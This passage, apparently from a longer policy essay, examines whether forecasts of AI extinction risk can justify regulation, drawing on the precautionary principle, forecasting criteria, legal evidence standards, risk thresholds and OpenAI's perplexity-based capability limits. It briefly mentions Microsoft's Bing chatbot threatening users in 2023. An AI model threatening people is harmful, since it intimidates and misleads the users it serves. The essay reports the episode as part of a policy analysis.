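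In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. The 2025 statement on superintelligence comes close to this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every option, including the restriction itself. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, so the principle forbids building it and also forbids doing nothing, which would let the building continue. A ban might prevent cures for fatal diseases or push development into secret military laboratories, so the principle forbids a ban too. Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, usually the ones their own choice would create.

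For catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can estimate, Sunstein favours a narrower rule, under which governments take precautions against the worst outcome without waiting for reliable probabilities, provided the precautions do not cost too much or create comparable dangers. Applying this rule to AI still requires a judgement about *e*.

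## Deciding whether a forecast should guide regulation

Sunstein would let governments take precautions against a catastrophe without a reliable estimate of its probability. Legislators still hear estimates, and have to decide how much to rely on them. Scholars of prediction, judges and AI policy specialists have proposed tests for that decision. Forecasts of extinction from AI fail nearly all of these tests, so the main disagreement is about what a government should do with a forecast that fails.

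### Five criteria from the earth sciences

Around the turn of the century, Daniel Sarewitz, Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly led a study of ten kinds of prediction, including floods, earthquakes, asteroids, nuclear waste and climate change. According to Pielke, they concluded that predictions have the most potential to improve decisions under five conditions:

1. *Known skill.* Decision-makers know how good such predictions are.
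2. *Experience.* They are used to understanding and acting on predictions of this kind.
3. *A short time to the outcome.* The event follows soon enough for people to compare many predictions with what happened.
4. *Few alternatives.* Decision-makers have little to rely on except a prediction.
5. *Understood consequences.* They know what each course of action would lead to, including the effects of a false alarm and of a missed event.

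Pielke and Conant (2003), in *Best Practices in Prediction for Decision-Making*, define skill as the improvement over a naive forecast.

Only weather forecasting met all five conditions. The US National Weather Service issues more than 10 million forecasts a year, so people learn by trial and error how far to trust them. Without that experience, people can easily trust a forecast too much. Pielke and Conant quote an account from Brazil, where people know that traditional rain prophets are often wrong and seldom risk much on their predictions. Scientists' forecasts of El Niño are probably more accurate, but people have taken great risks on them and turned against the scientists when the forecasts failed.

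The table applies the five criteria to two kinds of AI forecast.

| Criterion | Weather tomorrow | AI test scores next year | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known skill | Yes | Partly, from a few years of scored forecasts | No |
| Experience | Yes | A little | None |
| Short time to the outcome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few alternatives | Yes | No, because officials can test each new model | Disputed |
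| Understood consequences | Yes | Partly | Disputed |

A forecast can fail these criteria and still be right. In 1981 a report warned that zebra mussels could spread into the Great Lakes. Officials had little experience with ecological forecasts and did nothing, and by 2003 the mussels were costing $20 million to $100 million a year. Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about ozone would also have failed the criteria, since nobody knew how reliable such forecasts were and the worst losses lay decades ahead.

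In such cases, Pielke advises looking for ways to act that don't depend on prediction. For example, engineers planning nuclear waste storage first tried to predict how groundwater would move over thousands of years. They later turned to designs that would work under many possible futures.

### A good forecast that failed and a bad one that helped

In February 1997, forecasters predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Residents had lived through a 48.8-foot flood in 1979, so the forecast reassured them. In April the river reached 54 feet and caused up to $2 billion in damage.

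The forecast that officials blamed was about as accurate as usual. Pielke and Conant report that the Weather Service's crest forecasts for the town had been wrong by 10% on average between 1982 and 1996, which is 4.9 feet on a forecast of 49 feet. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the forecast, their standard deviation was about 6.1 feet and the chance of a crest of 54 feet or more was about one in five, which nobody explained to the residents.

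The earthquake forecast for Parkfield, California, was much worse. Moderate earthquakes had struck there about every 22 years since 1857. In 1985 two seismologists gave a 95% chance of another by 1993, and a national council had endorsed their method, according to the US Geological Survey. No such earthquake came by then, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck in 2004, but *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Jackson and Kagan, 2006) does not count it as a late success, because it differed in character from the prediction and would also have been expected by chance.

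Even so, the prediction brought seismologists together with local officials and emergency managers, who improved the area's preparations. Pielke concludes that good decisions depend more on how people use a prediction than on whether it comes true.

The contrast between Grand Forks and Parkfield is slightly oversimplified. An accurate forecast of 54 feet would have helped Grand Forks a great deal. The bad forecast did little harm at Parkfield because a stronger building is useful whenever the earthquake comes. Measures tied to a date depend more on accurate timing. A ten-year moratorium that began in 1985, for example, would have ended nine years before the earthquake. The lesson for AI is therefore narrower than Pielke's, namely that governments can act on a poor forecast if the measure will still be worth having when the forecast gets the timing wrong.

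### What courts and elicitation specialists require

American judges decide which experts a jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told them to check that an expert's method is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. Judges may consider whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether it is widely accepted, but no single factor is decisive.

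The short-range Covid-19 ensemble had a known error rate, since its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, but an estimate of extinction has none and never will. The test is most useful when a judge applies it to each part of an argument separately. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate of laboratory infections came from accident records, so a judge might admit it but exclude their much less certain estimate of how often an infection would start a pandemic. Similarly, Hubinger could testify that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which he is well placed to know, even if the judge excluded his 10% estimate.

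Courts can exclude doubtful evidence because the law specifies what happens next, usually that the side with the burden of proof loses. A regulator who excludes every doubtful forecast leaves the public exposed to the risks those forecasts describe, though excluding them may still be the right choice.

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has questioned experts on subjects from climate to the price of small reactors, begins *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* by asking whether anyone has predictive expertise on the subject being forecast. People can know a great deal about a topic without being able to forecast it, and this is more likely the more outcomes depend on how people and societies behave rather than on physical science. Extinction by AI depends on both. AI researchers may be able to judge how hard a system would be to control, but they have no special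 ability to predict how governments would respond.

Morgan also shows why a single quick answer is unreliable. In his example, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. A careful interviewer asks about such extremes before asking for a best estimate, because people who start from a best estimate seldom adjust far enough from it. Even physicists give ranges that are too narrow. For more than two decades, the stated margins of error on the recommended speed of light excluded the value now accepted.

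His other recommendations bear directly on the numbers in the AI debate:

- Choose experts to cover every major school of thought, rather than to represent a profession as an opinion poll would.
- Show the range of their answers instead of combining them, because an average of people who hold different theories may represent nobody's view.
- Ask for numbers, because words are too vague. When members of a committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency said what "likely" meant to them, the lowest probabilities they would accept differed by a factor of about 10,000.

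Without a number, a legislator cannot tell whether "a serious risk" means 20% or one in 50,000. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather experts state their fears plainly than present them as probabilities. But a number from an expert elicitation is no substitute for research. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) reserves the method for cases where the best available research will not support a timely decision. AI policy is plausibly such a case. Even then, a proper elicitation takes a lot of time and work, and a probability posted on X does not qualify as one.

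### Who has to prove what

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle matters most when a restriction is burdensome and the burden falls unevenly. For example, a company might have to give up the freely downloadable AI models it depends on because of a danger its owners have good reason to doubt. For less burdensome measures, such as preparing for job losses, they accept forecasts that would not satisfy everyone. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

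The principle is a strong objection when a government cannot explain its estimate. Taken literally, though, it would block most early action on new dangers. In 1984, after official estimates of ozone loss had fallen, a reasonable person could have rejected the case for restricting CFCs. The principle also considers only the freedom of those being regulated. People who never agreed to let a company expose them to a risk of death have a claim to the state's protection, and reasonable people can reject the company's belief that its product is safe.

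Uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk has little reason to be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions would increase it. Whether a state still needs more reason to act than to refrain depends on whether one considers harm the government causes worse than harm it allows, which no forecast can settle.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also object to high standards of evidence because companies have used them to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian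 AI safety bill, and challenge readers to tell them apart.

The resemblance proves less than Casper and colleagues suggest, because people who saw no danger in gene splicing also asked for evidence, and they were right. Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that the available evidence is skewed. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that could later be used against them in court. Some failures also come with little warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986, a record statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

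Regulators who rely on companies for information also risk what *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls information capture, in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Campaigners for a ban select evidence too. Pielke and Conant distinguish advocates, who try to narrow the choices, from researchers who add to them, and a legislator should ask which kind of expert is speaking.

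Separating two kinds of regulation makes much of the dispute easier to resolve. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list their ingredients is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is also a reason to adopt a process rule that will produce the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they too want policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

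### When a number hides a choice of values

Some critics would object to governing by forecast even if the forecasts were good. Recht cites Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, who calls quantified risk assessments and forecasts "technologies of hubris". She worries that they turn a decision about what matters into a technical problem, which shuts out everyone without the right training. British vets were shut out in this way in 2001, when they could not inspect the calculation behind the foot-and-mouth cull.

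Sarewitz and Pielke argue in *Prediction in science and policy* (1999) that forecasting can replace moral and political debate, and that paying for more of it can look like action while postponing a difficult choice. Politicians may therefore welcome it. By 1998 Congress had given more than $13 billion to a climate research programme whose main purpose was prediction. Scientists learned a great deal, but the political controversy did not ease.

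Experiments on weakened bacteria largely settled the argument over gene splicing, and research flights into the ozone hole settled the main question about CFCs. These cases contradict Sarewitz's stronger claim, as Recht describes it, that science is bound to prolong disputes over restrictions because opponents can always ask for another experiment. But both disputes were about a physical mechanism, and no experiment can show how much a country should sacrifice to protect people not yet born.

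Calculations can also expose choices about how large a loss to count and how much to give up to avoid it. In Jones's model, for example, the acceptable risk explicitly depends on what people hope to gain from AI. These choices are most likely to stay hidden when an official announces only the result. Legislators can guard against this by taking the probability from experts and making the choices themselves, in public.

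### Matching the measure to the forecast

The table sets out what a forecast would have to establish for each kind of measure, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What the forecast has to establish | Whether current forecasts do so |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting: registration of models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Serious harm is plausible | Yes |
| Outside testing of models that used a great deal of computing power | Such models are more likely to have dangerous abilities | Yes, roughly |
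| Safeguards once a model shows a certain ability | The ability adds real risk, and the safeguards reduce it | Partly, in fields such as biology |
| A temporary pause | Danger may arrive before safety methods do, and the pause would help them catch up | Disputed |
| A permanent ban | The risk will stay too high whatever researchers learn, and the ban will hold | No |

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, most of which belong in the top two rows, and call the downside of registration practically negligible. They may understate the downside, since paperwork burdens a small company more than it does Google. But a mistaken reporting rule is easy to correct, and the reports would help regulators judge whether it was a mistake.

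The middle rows raise the question of what should trigger a rule. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare three triggers:

- *Computing power* is easy to measure before training begins, but a poor guide to danger. They would use it only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.
- *Capability*, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, is closer to the danger, and testers can measure it.
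- *Estimated risk* is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

Regulators of older industries base rules directly on estimates of risk. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between such limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

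Both forecasts put the risk from AI above the level that nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable. Extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, 100 times the British limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 averages about 0.005% a year, which is half the limit but about 50 times the broadly acceptable level. So even the estimate from the forecasters sceptics prefer would put AI in the range where companies must keep reducing the risk.

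Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise against basing any decision on such estimates alone. Nuclear engineers can build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while an estimate for AI may be little more than a guess. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Fouchier, who wanted to continue his work, reached his figure of 33 billion years through a series of favourable assumptions. But a company that has set no limit in advance can decide afterwards that the risk it found was acceptable.

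Their solution is to use risk estimates to help choose the capability that triggers a rule. The biosecurity survey described earlier provides numbers for an example:

1. *Choose a limit.* Suppose a government decides that AI may add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.
2. *Estimate what the capability adds.* The median expert put that chance at 0.3% to begin with, and at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The ability adds 0.95 points, which is over the limit.
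3. *Estimate what safeguards remove.* With protection built into the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate was 0.4%. The ability then adds only 0.1 points.

The government would therefore require both safeguards before anyone released a model with that ability. If the experts had overestimated the added risk fivefold, the ability would add 0.19 points and the rule would be unnecessary. If they had underestimated it fivefold, the safeguards would leave exactly 0.5 points, with no margin. The estimate is good enough to justify watching the ability, but not to set the rule without other evidence, such as laboratory trials.

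A capability trigger also removes the need to forecast dates. Forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test only after 2030. A law timed for 2030 would therefore have come five years late, while one tied to the test result would have applied at once.

### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's objections

The choice of measure became a practical question on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

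Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the power of the model's average log score, which is also used to grade human forecasters. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of 1 in 8, its average log score is 2.08 and its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is attractive because it gives one number for any language model and tends to improve steadily as models grow.

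Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A company close to the limit could use it to make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. The limit would then speed up a kind of progress that is perhaps more dangerous than the kind it restricts.

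Both companies would be bound by any agreed limit, so neither is a neutral judge of it. Kaplan's objections are still strong, and they apply to any single score that companies have a reason to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues' division of labour suggests a more modest role for perplexity. Like computing power, it could identify the models that need close examination, while tests of specific dangerous abilities would determine what safeguards those models need. Neither measure would show how likely a catastrophe is.

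### The 10% estimate, criterion by criterion

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. We can now judge how well that estimate supports a pause of about a year on training more advanced systems, and how well it supports a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill combines such a ban with a pause.

| Criterion | As support for a pause | As support for a permanent ban |
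|---|---|---|
| Clear event and date | Mostly, though it is a lower bound | The date is a problem, since the ban would outlast the decade |
| Stated assumptions about policy | None | None |
| Basis | Personal judgement, with one checkable reason | The same |
| Known skill or error rate | None | None |
| Experience with such forecasts | None | None |
| Short time to the outcome | No, but related predictions could be checked during the pause | No |
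| Few alternatives | Disputed | Disputed |
| Understood consequences | Partly | Poorly |

Nobody can know how good Hubinger is at forecasting extinction, and a record of short-range forecasts would not show it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore not use his estimate to justify regulation. Under Morgan's guidance, it could still be one answer among many in a proper elicitation that also included sceptics. Evaluators who value inside knowledge of an AI company will give the estimate more weight than those who think such companies attract people with unusual views.

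Hubinger's stated reason, that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, supports waiting until somebody has one, but not a ban that continues after that. Justifying the longer ban requires the separate claim that superintelligence can never be made safe, or that no government could be trusted to judge when it was. Some experts believe this, but it does not follow from a forecast about the next ten years.

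Sceptics will say that governments can test models and require safeguards as abilities appear, without relying on forecasts. People who fear a sudden loss of control will reply that testers might discover the crucial ability too late. The two sides disagree about how much warning there would be, and staged tests of current systems could provide some evidence on that.

The losses from a short pause are fairly predictable, but its effect on the danger depends on how fast safety research moves and what other countries do. The losses from a permanent ban could be modest or enormous, depending on whether less powerful AI could supply most of the new medicines or only superintelligence could.

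The threshold formula combines these judgements. Suppose three evaluators read Hubinger's post. The first accepts its 10% estimate. The second gives the estimate a 20% chance of being well founded and otherwise uses the superforecasters' 0.38%, for a combined risk of 2.3%. The third gives the estimate a 5% chance of being well founded and otherwise puts the risk at 0.01%, for a combined risk of 0.5%. As before, the loss is 100 years of national output. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

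| Measure | Threshold | Evaluator at 10% | At 2.3% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause that costs 10% of a year's output and removes a tenth of the risk | 1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same pause, if it removes only a fiftieth | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Ban that costs one year's output and removes 90% of the risk | 1.1% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban that costs ten years' output and removes 90% | 11% | No | No | No |
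| Pause or ban that increases the risk | None | No | No | No |

The evaluator who puts the risk at 10% is close to supporting even the burdensome ban. Hubinger said "more than 10%", so someone who read the post as meaning 15% would support it. The evaluator who puts the risk at 2.3% would accept an effective ban that imposed little burden but reject a pause that achieved little.

On balance, the estimate gives some support to a pause, provided that the pause has a purpose, such as developing and testing safety methods, and a condition for ending it. The support is weak because the estimate is one person's undocumented judgement, and a legislator who requires a public justification for every restriction could reasonably give it no weight. The estimate gives less support to a permanent ban. It can help to show that building superintelligence now would be reckless, but supporters of a permanent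 ban also have to show that building it would still be reckless in 2050.
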